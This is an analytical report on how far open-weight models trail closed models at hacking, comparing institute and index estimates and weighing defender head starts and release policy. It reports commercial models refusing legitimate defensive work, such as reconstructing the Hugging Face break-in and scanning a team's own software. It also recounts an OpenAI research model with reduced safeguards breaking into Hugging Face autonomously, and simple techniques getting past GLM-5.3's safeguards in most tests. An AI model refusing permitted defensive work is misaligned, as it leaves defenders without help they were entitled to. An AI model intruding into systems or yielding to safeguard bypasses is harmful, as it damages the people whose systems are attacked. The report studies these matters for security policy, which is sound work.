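Better scaffolds and more retries also help closed models. Semgrep's product, for instance, tripled GPT-5.5's score at finding one kind of flaw, a larger gain than any in the CyberEvolver table. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026), which tested general assistant tasks rather than hacking, found that among Anthropic's models, the choice of scaffold mattered more for the stronger ones on the harder tasks.

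Improving the setup for the open-weight model alone will make the lag look too short. On CAISI's CTF set, GLM-5.2 scored 39% and Opus 4.6 scored 46%. If a better scaffold raised GLM-5.2 to 49%, its lag would appear to fall from about five months to four when compared with the published closed scores. But if the same scaffold raised Opus 4.6 to 56% and later closed models by a similar amount, the lag would still be about five months. To find the real effect, the evaluator has to rerun the older closed models with the new scaffold.

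Extra training can shorten the lag even if better scaffolds raise open and closed scores equally, because outsiders can freely retrain only open-weight models. Closed developers do their own training, and most of its benefit is already in the scores of the models they release. There is still little evidence that extra training shortens the lag for the strongest open-weight models.

### How much AISI underestimates open-weight models

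AISI thinks its untuned setup "likely slightly underestimates" what open-weight models can do. For GLM-5.2, the evidence mostly supports "slightly". The higher token limit did not change which closed models GLM-5.2 matched, and its score rose by less than 4 percentage points when Japan's AI Safety Institute adjusted its scaffold for ExploitBench. Refusals also had little effect. DeepSeek V4 Pro sometimes refused reverse-engineering tasks, but AISI still obtained results for them.

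A more ambitious scaffold, such as CyberEvolver, might add more. It beat plain retries by an average of 13.6 points across the models and tests it was tried on. If GLM-5.2 gained that much on CAISI's CTF set and closed models gained nothing, its lag would shrink by about six weeks, since closed models were improving by roughly 10 points a month in early 2026. Closed models would almost certainly gain something too, so the real reduction would be smaller.

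The statement is less certain for other models. The Japanese institute's first run missed most of GLM-5.3's skill, which appeared only after the same adjustments. AISI's results for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro show no shortfall that large, but a smaller one would be harder to notice. Tuning the scaffold separately for GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 would show directly whether the two still match.

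## How many months the lag ran and why the estimates differ

Estimates of how far open-weight models trail closed ones at hacking range from about two to ten months. Most compare one or two open-weight models with a few closed ones. Epoch AI and Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, instead used results from many models to build a single scale of skill and placed open-weight models on it.

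### Epoch AI's cyber index

On 16 October 2026, Epoch AI reported that open-weight models trailed closed ones in hacking by six to seven months. The figure comes from the Cyber ECI, a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index that uses only security tests. In June, Epoch AI listed 15 benchmarks in it:

| Kind of test | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
| CTF challenges | UK AISI's four-level suite, Cybench, InterCode-CTF, OpenAI's selection from NYU CTF Bench |
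| Triggering or exploiting flaws | CVE-Bench, CyberGym, ExploitBench, ExploitGym, SCONE-Bench (programs that hold cryptocurrency), XBOW's web attacks |
| Long attacks | UK AISI's cyber ranges, OpenAI's cyber ranges, CyScenarioBench |
| Other | CTI-REALM (defensive work), NL2Bash (turning plain instructions into commands) |

Only four of the 15 are CTF tests, so the index measures hacking in a much broader sense.

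To put the benchmarks on one scale, Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve to each of them. The curve links a model's index score to the result the model should get on that benchmark. Two numbers define it: a midpoint M, the index score at which a model gets 50%, and a steepness s. For a model with index score C:

expected result = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s × (C − M)))

Suppose a benchmark has a midpoint of 155 and a steepness of 0.2. A model with an index score of 155 should get 50%, one with 160 should get 73%, and one with 165 should get 88%. A result of 73% therefore implies an index score of 160. Other benchmarks might imply 157 or 164, and the model's index score is the number that best fits all its results. CAISI's formula has the same shape, but CAISI applied it to individual tasks and gave every task the same steepness.

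The method can compare models that took different tests, but it can't make up for missing results. Many of the June figures came from companies' reports on their own models, and those reports rarely cover open-weight models. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, warn that some index scores depend on only a few tests. Published results for GLM-5.3, the leading open-weight model, include no CTF score, so its position probably depends mostly on exploit-writing tests.

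GLM-5.3 scored 160. GPT-5.4, from March, scored 157. Two models from April, GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview, scored 162 and 165. The leaders in October, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, both scored 171.

Epoch AI's estimate of six to seven months appears to count back from October, when it was published, rather than from August, when GLM-5.3 came out. On 16 October, Mythos Preview was 6.3 months old and GPT-5.4 was 7.4 months old. Counting back from GLM-5.3's announcement on 14 August gives a release-date lag of 4.2 to 5.3 months. A straight line between the scores of GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview reaches 160 in mid-March, which makes the lag about five months. CAISI estimated a lag of four months for GLM-5.3.

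A lag counted to the present reasonably describes how old the best freely available hacking skill is. But it grows by a month every month until a better open-weight model comes out, so it will usually be longer than a lag measured between release dates.

### Epoch AI's general index

Epoch AI's general index gave shorter lags. In October 2025, Epoch AI put the average lag at three months. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) put it at four months for the period since January 2026 and described the gap as slightly larger than before.

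The score gap also rose from about seven points to eight, but these figures are not comparable because new results changed the scale between the October and May data. OpenAI's o3 was about six points behind GPT-5 in the October data, and the same two models were less than three points apart in the data Epoch AI published in May. The lags in months are comparable, but a change of one month is small when major closed models come out a month or two apart.

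### Lyptus Research's time horizons

Lyptus Research measured skill by time horizon, the length of task, in hours of a human expert's time, that a model completes half of the time. Evaluators first estimate how long people need for each task. They then run the model on the tasks and fit a curve of its success rate against task length. If the model solves most ten-minute tasks, half of the three-hour tasks and few of the ten-hour ones, its horizon is three hours. (AISI's task-length estimates use the stricter threshold of 80%, which gives shorter horizons.)

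Ten professional security experts took part in the Lyptus study, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex had horizons of about three hours when limited to two million tokens. The best models' horizon had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024.

The doubling time converts a difference in horizons into months:

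lag ≈ doubling time × log₂(closed model's horizon ÷ open-weight model's horizon)

*Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a summary of the study, puts Z.ai's GLM-5, released in February 2026, 5.7 months behind closed models. The doubling time is also 5.7 months. The two figures would match if GLM-5's horizon was roughly an hour and a half, about half that of the leading closed models, but the match could also be an error in the summary. The Decoder reports the doubling time but not the lag, so the lag is less certain.

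The result also depends heavily on the token budget. When Lyptus reran the tasks that GPT-5.3-Codex had failed with a larger budget of ten million tokens, the model's horizon rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5. That equals ten months of progress at the recent pace, although part of the gain came from the second attempt. GLM-5's lag would stay at 5.7 months if it gained as much from the larger budget as GPT-5.3-Codex did, but would be almost 16 months if it gained nothing.

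Horizons from different studies shouldn't be plotted on one trend line. *Extending cyber task horizons* (Peters, 2025) used the same approach on five benchmarks in June 2025 and found that the best models had a horizon of only six minutes with one attempt per task. Going from six minutes to about three hours by February 2026 would mean a doubling every seven weeks, far faster than Peters's estimate of five months or Lyptus's of 5.7. Most of the difference between the two horizons must come from the tasks and the setup.

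### The estimates side by side

The table lists the estimates in order of publication. An asterisk marks a lag calculated from published scores when the evaluator did not report one.

| Published | Source | Open-weight model | Closest closed model | Kind of task | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Zhang and colleagues | Llama 3.1 405B | Between Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o | CTF, with guidance | 2.3–4.8* |
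| 2025 | METR | DeepSeek's mid-2025 models | Best models of late 2024 | Software | 5–10* |
| August 2025 | Wallace and colleagues | gpt-oss, with extra training | Below o3 | CTF | More than 3.6* |
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | Leading models | Various | General | 3 |
| December 2025 | CAISI | gpt-oss | Opus 4 | CTF | About 2* |
| December 2025 | CAISI | DeepSeek V3.1 | Below Opus 4 | CTF | At least 3, roughly 4–6.5* |
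| December 2025 | CAISI | Kimi K2 Thinking | Below Opus 4 | CTF | At least 5.5, roughly 6–9* |
| 2026 | Lyptus Research | GLM-5 | Not named | Hacking, by time horizon | 5.7 |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 | Reasoning | 3–6 |
| May 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5 | General | 8 |
| May 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Below Opus 4.6 | CTF, partly imputed | At least 2, roughly 4* |
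| May 2026 | Edwards and Emberson | Leading models | Various | General | 4 |
| July 2026 | AISI | Models from January to September 2025 | Not named | Hacking | 6–10 |
| July 2026 | AISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.5 | Narrow cyber tasks | 5 |
| July 2026 | AISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Below Sonnet 4.5 | Long attack | More than 7 |
| July 2026 | AISI | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | Narrow cyber tasks | 4 |
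| July 2026 | AISI | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.5 | Long attack | Almost 7 |
| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | Hacking, combined | 4 |
| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Below Opus 4.6 | CTF | About 5* |
| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | General | 6 |
| July 2026 | UK AISI and CAISI | Kimi K3 | Between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview | Long attack | About 5, possibly 3–8* |
| September 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.3 | Leading models of mid-April | Hacking | 4 |
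| October 2026 | Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | Between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview | Hacking, combined | 6–7 to October, about 5 to release* |

For models released in 2026, estimates based on short tasks and combined hacking scores put the lag at four months to just under six, if all are measured up to the open-weight model's release. This range excludes the rough estimate from DeepSeek V4 Pro's partial CTF result. The longer estimates come from tests of long attacks or general ability.

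### What the tests cover

The lag tends to be two or three months longer on long attacks. In AISI's tests of GLM-5.2, it was almost three months longer. Kimi K3 may be an exception, but its result depends on ten attempts that varied widely.

GLM-5.3 also compares less well with Mythos Preview on long attacks than on exploit writing, where the two were roughly level on ExploitBench. In Irregular's test, GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 scenarios at least once, so at most 23% of its runs succeeded if each scenario got the same number of runs. Reports on that test gave no score for Mythos Preview, but Epoch AI lists a result Anthropic published in June, in which Mythos Preview completed 29.2% of its runs on CyScenarioBench. If the scenarios were similar in both tests, GLM-5.3 probably still trailed on long attacks, though with only 13 scenarios, the difference could be due to chance.

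Chinese models usually trail by longer when tests cover other subjects as well as hacking. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 trailed by six months overall and four in hacking. The difference was bigger for GLM-5, which Lyptus put 5.7 months behind in hacking. On the general index, it scored 146.6, just below the 147.3 of o3, a model almost ten months older. But the margin of error on GLM-5's score runs from 144 to 153, a range that includes the scores of much newer models.

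The effect depends on which subjects an evaluator adds. For example, open-weight models trailed by about seven months on a test of furniture assembly from photographs that Epoch AI published in September. But Epoch AI's average lag for general ability was four months, a little shorter than GLM-5.3's five-month lag in hacking.

### Which models the evaluator compares

Counting only Chinese models, if they all have open weights, can lengthen the lag but can't shorten it. On Cybench in 2025, leaving out the American gpt-oss would have added at least three months to the lag. Excluding American models mattered much less in 2026, when the leading open-weight models were Chinese.

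A comparison between countries may also include closed Chinese models, which could make the lag shorter. Qwen 3.6 Plus, which Alibaba released only through its own service at the end of March 2026, scored 149.1 on Epoch AI's general index. That was less than a point above Kimi K2.5, then the best open-weight model in Epoch AI's data. The open-weight GLM-5.1 passed Qwen 3.6 Plus a week later.

Measuring the lag with an open-weight model that is not the best at hacking has a similar effect. In *DeepSeek v4 thinks different*, Lebovic (2026) ran DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.1 on ten scenarios in which a model had to find and exploit a flaw by itself. V4 did worse than GLM-5.1, which had come out more than two weeks earlier. If GLM-5.1 was at least as good as Opus 4.5, open-weight models trailed closed ones by at most four and a half months in early April, and V4's five-month lag slightly overstates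 the gap.

Counting closed models that few people can use, such as Mythos Preview, lengthens the estimated lag. Without Mythos Preview, the closed-model line on the cyber index runs from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 and reaches GLM-5.3's score in early April, so the lag falls from about five months to 4.4.

Closed developers also finish models before announcing them, and counting from that earlier date would lengthen the lag. According to Epoch AI, an early internal version of Mythos Preview was already about as good at hacking as GPT-5.5. For defenders, the date when they can first use a closed model matters most. The date when the model first existed is better for measuring how quickly other developers catch up, but companies seldom publish it.

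### One matching model or a trend line

AISI matches each open-weight model to the closed model with the most similar results, so its lag estimates can jump by the time between two closed releases. GPT-5.2 came out in December 2025 and Opus 4.6 eight weeks later. An open-weight model with results halfway between theirs would get a lag about four weeks too long or too short, depending on which one AISI chose.

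A trend line avoids these jumps, but it makes the lag look too short after closed models improve suddenly and too long if they have fallen below their trend. In June, Epoch AI found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in closed models since early 2025, with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months. If an open-weight model had equalled Mythos Preview in mid-August, a direct match would give a lag of 4.2 months. The June trend line does not reach that level until early November, so by that measure the open-weight model would be almost three months ahead of closed models.

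### Familiar tests and easy tests

If a developer trains a model on a public test or its solutions, the model's measured lag on that test will be too short. GLM-5.2's weak result on PortBench, CAISI's private programming test, may be a sign of this problem in coding, but the hacking results show no clear sign of it. Training on public solutions should have made GLM-5.2's lag shorter on CAISI's public CTF challenges than on AISI's own tasks, but the lag was about five months on the public challenges and four on AISI's tasks. Closed models may also have trained on public solutions, which would hide the effect.

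Tests on which scores are near the maximum also make the lag look too short. On the S-shaped curve, going from 95% to 98% takes about as much extra skill as going from 50% to 73%, but an average of raw scores counts the first gain as 3 points and the second as 23.

*How far do open weights trail the frontier* found that the result depended on the choice of index, and gave this as the suspected reason. A chart based on the Artificial Analysis index showed the lag collapsing in recent months, while one based on Epoch AI's index did not.

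Even with the curve, an evaluator has to know the highest score a model could reach. Around 5% of CyberGym's task descriptions are too vague, so Epoch AI set the maximum at 95%, but it suspects the true limit is lower. It set ExploitGym's maximum at 65% because many of the software flaws in that test probably can't lead to a full attack. If CyberGym's true limit is below 95%, the best models are closer to it than the index shows, and their lead is larger than their scores indicate.

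### Five or eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro

Estimates for a single model differ most for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which AISI put five months behind closed models and CAISI eight. Most of the difference arises because the two institutes measured different things. AISI's estimate covers narrow cyber tasks, while hacking made up only a fifth of CAISI's rating.

The estimated lag depends partly on which subjects are tested. CAISI later found that GLM-5.2's lag was two months shorter in hacking than overall. If the same was true of V4, CAISI's figure for hacking alone would have been about six months. V4's partial CTF result suggests roughly four months, but that is probably too low.

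The other month of difference between the estimates is within the uncertainty of AISI's match, because Clark reads AISI's chart as allowing a lag of up to about eight months. CAISI's use of a trend line explains very little of the difference, because its direct comparison with GPT-5 also gave about eight months.

The two figures are therefore compatible. Five to six months is the best estimate of V4's lag on short hacking tasks, and eight months is a reasonable estimate of its general lag on CAISI's choice of tests. Neither applies to long attacks, where AISI found a lag of more than seven months but could not set an upper limit.

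### Whether the lag narrowed from 2025 to 2026

The lag on short hacking tasks probably narrowed, but the evidence comes almost entirely from one institute, AISI. It found lags of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, and of 4 and 5 months for the two it tested on narrow tasks in 2026. That change is larger than the error from choosing the wrong matching model. Closed models were improving quickly when AISI found the shorter lags, so open-weight models had to improve quickly as well.

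Part of the change may come from the choice of models. AISI tested likely leaders in 2026 but has not named its 2025 models. If some of those were weaker than the best available, the older range overstates the lag.

The results for gpt-oss make the starting point even less certain. It came out during the period that AISI's 2025 range covers, and CAISI's Cybench scores suggest it trailed by only about two months. If that was the true lag of the best open-weight model, the gap did not narrow. But OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss with o3 on other CTF challenges puts the lag above 3.6 months, with no upper limit, so the lag may well have been within AISI's range.

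CAISI's 2025 results are consistent with some narrowing of the lag. Kimi K2 Thinking trailed by roughly six to nine months on Cybench, while GLM-5.2 trailed by about five months on the newer CTF set. These estimates are rough and come from different tests, and Kimi K2 Thinking was not clearly the best open-weight model of its time.

The lag on long attacks shows no clear change, since GLM-5.2 and V4 still trailed by about as much as open models did in 2025. On Epoch AI's general index, the lag grew slightly, from three months to four. The lag also did not narrow noticeably during the summer of 2026. CAISI estimated it at about four months for both GLM-5.2 in June and GLM-5.3 in August.

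Comparing figures from different evaluators can make the lag appear to grow or shrink. It seems to nearly triple between Epoch AI's three months in October 2025 and CAISI's eight in May 2026, but to fall by more than half between AISI's upper figure of ten months and CAISI's four. AISI could settle much of the question of how the lag has changed by publishing its 2025 results for each model, because it chose its 70 narrow tasks to allow comparisons over time.

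## What the lag implies for the spread of offensive cyber skill

AISI argues that the lag between closed and open-weight models gives defenders time to prepare. Organisations with access to the best closed models can use them to find and repair weaknesses before anyone can download an equally skilled model without the same safeguards. AISI calls this period short because leading open-weight models trailed by four to seven months in its 2026 tests.

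The lag prevents harm only if defenders get the closed model, use it to find flaws and install the fixes while attackers have no equally good alternative. The open-weight model that ends the lag also has to be one that attackers can run and want to use. Test scores help estimate when that model arrives, but they don't measure the other steps.

### What defenders did with their head start

The clearest example is Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Organisations with access to it through Project Glasswing had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by late May 2026. Then, 4.7 months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, which roughly equalled it on one exploit-writing test. Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic present those months as a head start over attackers.

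Finding a flaw protects nobody until the software's maker writes a fix and users install it. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site. He expected AI to uncover many hidden flaws in a short time, which would force companies and governments to update their systems quickly. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that software makers did issue patches at record rates over the summer. Organisations may have installed far fewer patches than were issued.

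Published fixes also help attackers find vulnerabilities, as GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox showed. An organisation that installs updates slowly could therefore be in more danger at the end of the preparation period than at the start.

The best closed models may also matter less to defenders than the Glasswing figure suggests. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) notes that researchers can already find many of the same bugs without such models, and that the security company Aisle claimed better results than Mythos in several tests. If so, even without access to Mythos, defenders could have prepared and attackers could have found some of the same flaws.

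### Defenders whom closed models turned away

Many defenders can't use the closed model's full skill during the months it leads. Most organisations were not in Project Glasswing, and the safeguards on public models sometimes block defensive work.

In July 2026, an autonomous AI agent broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later traced the break-in mainly to one of its own internal research models, which it had been testing with reduced safeguards. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) reports that Hugging Face wanted to use AI models to reconstruct the break-in from more than 17,000 recorded actions, but commercial models refused because the records contained real attack commands. The team finished the work with GLM-5.2 on its own machines, which also kept the evidence inside the company.

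GLM-5.2 was about four months behind closed models on short hacking tasks, but the lag hardly mattered to Hugging Face, which needed a model that would not refuse to read the files. The case doesn't show how often such refusals happen or how much GLM-5.2 sped up the investigation. Hugging Face recommended keeping closed developers' safeguards and having a vetted model ready on private machines for work that hosted models reject.

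Andrew Ng, founder of the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes a similar experience in *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security*. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol refused his team's security requests, including one to scan the team's own software, OpenWorker. In *When guardrails go wrong*, he cites Hugging Face as evidence that open-weight models make defence easier.

### How long a head start has to be

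Commey built a mathematical model of whether a developer should release an AI model's weights. It covers three groups: sophisticated attackers, such as state agencies and organised criminals; opportunistic attackers, who use whatever is cheap and easy to get; and defenders. It separates how skilled the AI is, how long each group takes to obtain it, how long they then take to put it to use, and what harm or protection follows. Sophisticated attackers may not have to wait for anyone to publish weights, because they can steal them, train a model on a closed model's answers, buy access through an intermediary, or use a foreign model.

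One of Commey's results applies directly to the preparation period. Selected defenders get a model first, and everyone else gets it after a fixed time. The head start counts only if a defender puts protection in place before that date and before sophisticated attackers obtain an equal model by another route:

chance of a useful head start = μ ÷ (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ) × τ))

Here τ (tau) is the length of the period in years, μ (mu) is the yearly rate at which defenders put protection in place, and λ (lambda) is the yearly rate at which sophisticated attackers find a substitute. Commey's illustrative values are 2.5 for μ and 0.95 for λ. At those rates, defenders take an average of 1 ÷ 2.5 years, or just under five months, to put protection in place, and sophisticated attackers take an average of a little over a year to find a substitute.

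The table below gives the chances if the period lasts as long as the release-date lag. The middle row uses Commey's value for defenders, and the other two rows change only that value.

| Average time to put protection in place | Two-week period | Four-month period | Seven-month period | No time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 36% | 91% | 93% | 93% |
| Just under 5 months | 9% | 50% | 63% | 72% |
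| 12 months | 4% | 25% | 35% | 51% |

On these figures, how fast defenders install protection matters more than the exact length of the lag. Extending the lag from four months to seven, the two disputed estimates, raises the typical defender's chance of being protected in time by 13 percentage points. Cutting the time to install protection from five months to one raises it by about 40 points.

The two-week column matches a real case. Axios reports that Z.ai gave selected security partners access to GLM-5.3 in controlled environments during the two weeks before it released the weights. That was probably enough time to test the model's safeguards, but it gave defenders very little time to repair the flaws the model could find.

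These percentages depend on rates that nobody has measured. Commey stresses that there are three different quantities, of which only the first has been estimated for hacking: the release-date lag, the time an attacker needs to get a substitute, and the time to a working defence. The formula also assumes that each event is equally likely at any moment. A new open-weight model violates that assumption because it becomes available to every attacker on the same day.

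### Whom a delay holds back

Keeping a model closed delays some groups more than others. At Commey's illustrative rates, 39% of sophisticated attackers would still lack an equally capable model after a year, compared with 50% of defenders. Nearly all opportunistic attackers would still lack one, because they have few other ways to get it. Publishing the weights would therefore add the most new skill to opportunistic attackers, less to defenders and least to sophisticated attackers.

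This result supports part of each side's case. If state agencies find substitutes faster than small companies do, restriction leaves those companies at a disadvantage against their most capable opponents. But it also holds back the many people who would attack only if it were easy. Which effect is larger depends on how much damage those people would do and how much protection defenders would build with the same model.

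Commey compared four policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Publishing the weights with safeguards did best in 43.6% of them, giving defenders the model first in 31.3%, permanent control in 18.3%, and publishing with minimal restrictions in 6.8%. These percentages depend on the range of assumptions, so they are not probabilities. Permanent control did best in 7.7% of combinations when Commey narrowed the ranges and in 32.3% when Commey widened them.

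With the baseline values, the best policy was to give defenders the model first and publish it after about 1.7 years. Commey warns against reading that figure as a recommendation. No developer could guarantee defenders that head start, either. Anthropic still controlled Mythos Preview in August, but it couldn't stop Z.ai from publishing a model with similar skill at exploiting browser flaws.

### What an open-weight model costs to run

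Open-weight models are cheap at their developers' advertised prices. AISI compared two of them with the closed models they matched on its narrow cyber tasks. A range run is one 100-million-token attempt at a simulated network attack. The last column covers only tasks that both models in a pair solved every time.

| Model | Weights | One range run | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Closed | About $85 | $15.17 |
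| GLM-5.2 | Open | $46 | $6.12 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Closed | About $85 | $12.50 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Open | $1.19 | $0.28 |

The per-task costs are the fairer comparison, because V4, at $1.19, got less far than Opus 4.5 in the simulated attack. Per task, GLM-5.2 cost 40% as much as Opus 4.6, and V4 cost about one forty-fifth as much as Opus 4.5.

AISI did not run the open-weight models on their developers' own services, so its real costs may have been different. An attacker's costs could differ even more. DeepSeek can see every request sent by someone who pays its advertised price. Escaping all monitoring means running the model on private machines, and the advertised price doesn't cover those machines or the people who choose the targets and manage the attack.

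The hardware needed to run open-weight models varies widely. According to Commey, the smaller version of gpt-oss needs 16 gigabytes of memory, which some home computers have, and the larger one runs on a single 80-gigabyte graphics processor. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Moonshot recommends running it on at least 64 accelerators (specialised AI chips). GLM-5.3 needs more hardware than gpt-oss but less than Kimi K3. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* gives its size as 320 billion parameters. Stored at 8 bits each, those parameters would fill four 80-gigabyte processors, and the model needs additional memory while it runs.

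A lone amateur could download Kimi K3 on the day of its release but lack the hardware to run it, while a state agency or a rich criminal group could start within days. Evaluators measure the lag only up to the release date, so their figure doesn't reflect this difference. Renting machines lowers the barrier, and Ament and colleagues needed only about $1,000 of computing for each Firefox attack, but they were experts who knew what to ask for.

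Someone who downloads an open-weight model needs more than money and computers to carry out an attack. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) proposes that developers describe the attackers they have in mind by six attributes: technical skill, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. CTF scores measure what a model can do when an evaluator gives it good tools and a clear goal, but they don't show which of those attributes an attacker would still need. Zhang wants developers to settle this before they release weights.

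### How well the safeguards hold

Evaluators have found that safeguards on open-weight models do little to stop a determined user. AISI reports that they barely affected its tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop the model from attempting attacks. CAISI called GLM-5.2's performance on safeguards and security "mixed".

The strongest figures come from Anthropic, where Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests, but never worked on Claude models with their safeguards switched on. Anthropic was testing its own product against a competitor's, so someone else needs to check the contrast. The finding about GLM-5.3 is easier to accept because it fits what the government institutes found with earlier open-weight models.

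Safeguards that experts can remove might still put off casual users. Commey's model assumes that safeguards deter 62% of opportunistic misuse and reduce an AI model's defensive value to legitimate users by 13%. If simple techniques usually get past safeguards, as they did on GLM-5.3, safeguards could deter much less misuse than Commey assumes. That would weaken the case for publishing weights with safeguards, the policy that did best most often in Commey's comparison.

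Attackers can also get access to closed models. The NCSC has found attackers buying access to AI models from illegal resellers. Claude's safeguards may resist simple techniques, but a developer can't ban a customer for reselling access until it notices the reselling. Some attackers can therefore use closed models before any open-weight model matches them, so defenders have less time to prepare for those attackers than the length of the lag.

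### What attackers have done so far

Most public evidence on criminal use comes from the developers of closed models, because they can see what their customers ask. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) reviewed abuse reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Attackers mostly used the models to speed up familiar work, such as gathering information, writing and debugging malware, and composing phishing messages. They rarely used the models for new kinds of attack. Anthropic wrote that AI models "flatten the learning curve" for malicious actors, so closed models were already helping less skilled attackers.

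Attackers have since handed more of the work to AI. Happe and colleagues describe JadePuffer, a July 2026 case, as the first documented ransomware operation that an AI model carried out entirely. They also cite an autonomous break-in at Thailand's finance ministry, in which openly available software directed the AI.

However, Martin reports that between June and late September officials saw no increase in attacks comparable to the increase in patches. In June, the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the US, UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) had warned that AI could transform hacking within months. The NCSC's Dave Chismon still expected attacks to increase, because automated defence was not mature enough to rely on.

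Two months later, on 24 November, the NCSC did report that AI-assisted attacks had increased markedly in several sectors since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The agency attributed the attackers' greater speed and lower costs largely to freely available hacking software, combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". This software serves the same purpose as an evaluator's scaffold, and much of it was built for security testing. One such tool, Artex, was reportedly used in an October break-in at the European Commission, and the FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use it.

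GLM-5.3's weights came out at the end of August, so the timing fits the spread of open-weight skill, but it doesn't show that GLM-5.3 caused the rise. The NCSC's statement covers open models and resold closed ones together and gives no share for either, and better attack software would have raised the number of attacks even if the models had stayed the same. *GLM-5.3*, the Spanish-language article on the hosting company Donweb's blog, cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert as saying that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model by 6 October. This is weak evidence of safety, because five or six weeks is a short time for investigators to trace an attack, and a model on a private machine leaves no records with its developer.

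The NCSC also said that none of the weaknesses the attackers exploited were new. The tools worked faster than people, searched more thoroughly and cost little, but they were noisy and so easy to detect. Good security practice would have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen. The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) says more generally that AI is likely to raise the speed, scale and efficiency of attacks without changing what attackers want.

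For attacks of this kind, the lag offers almost no protection, because a model from seven months ago is good enough to find a forgotten password or an exposed server. The lag matters more for skills that open-weight models have only just acquired or still lack, such as writing exploits for well-defended software or completing a long attack. Public evidence of criminal use is also thinnest for these skills.

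### Whether restricting models is worth the cost

Some commentators conclude that restricting access is futile. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argues that governments should prepare for a world in which everyone can run a model as capable as Mythos 5 on a desktop computer. It calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and argues that governments should put less effort into guardrails and export bans and more into securing their own and private systems.

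The lag gives this view some support, because any exclusive period will probably last months, not years. A restriction can still succeed if it lasts long enough for defenders to repair the most serious flaws, even though everyone gets the skill later. Restricting Mythos Preview was itself a means of securing systems, so the two approaches aren't alternatives. The restriction's value depends on how many of those 10,000 flaws had been repaired, and how many users had installed the repairs, by the end of August.

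In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, the security researcher Joshua Saxe worries more about the freely available model than the restricted one. He argues that no single task holds back the criminal economy, so a private AI agent that helps with many tasks could change it deeply, for example by letting one person manage a team of hacking agents. On this view, a model somewhat behind the frontier can do more harm than a better one that few people can use. The NCSC's November findings are consistent with this view.

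Others want limits on open weights. In August, soon after Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, OpenAI president Greg Brockman warned about open-weight models with hacking skills at or near the state of the art, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Lambert disagrees, arguing that the lack of serious attacks traced to GLM-5.3 weakens the case for a ban. Fasano and colleagues judge that GLM-5.3's weak safeguards significantly increase what malicious actors can do, but acknowledge that the model can also help defenders.

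Companies on both sides of this debate have commercial interests in its outcome. Lawfare cites an Axios source close to the Trump administration, who said that leading AI companies or their allies lobby for a ban on open-weight models every three to five months. Commey points out that a closed developer earns subscription revenue from restriction whether or not the restriction makes anyone safer, and that an open-weight developer can gain users and weaken its competitors while other people suffer the harm from misuse. Commey concludes that a company's preferred policy is a poor guide to what is best for society.

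A ban in one country would also have limited reach. The leading open-weight models of 2026 were Chinese, and the Chinese government promotes open-source AI abroad. American export controls on chips may slow the training of future models, but they can't stop a Chinese company from publishing weights it has already trained. The US government's AI Action Plan also supports open-weight models.

Commey proposes tying a defenders-first release to results instead of a date. A developer would publish the weights once defenders had tested and installed the important patches and covered the open-source software that others depend on. This suits a developer that controls its own timing, but a competitor's release can still end the defenders-only period early. For emergencies like Hugging Face's, Commey suggests either a vetted model on the responders' own machines or a special mode on closed services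 for responders whose identity the provider has confirmed.

In July 2026, the White House announced a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle, which is meant to check flaws found by AI and pass them to the organisations that need to fix them. It addresses the slowest part of the preparation period, the step from finding a flaw to fixing it. The announcement gave no figures for how quickly organisations fixed the flaws passed to them.

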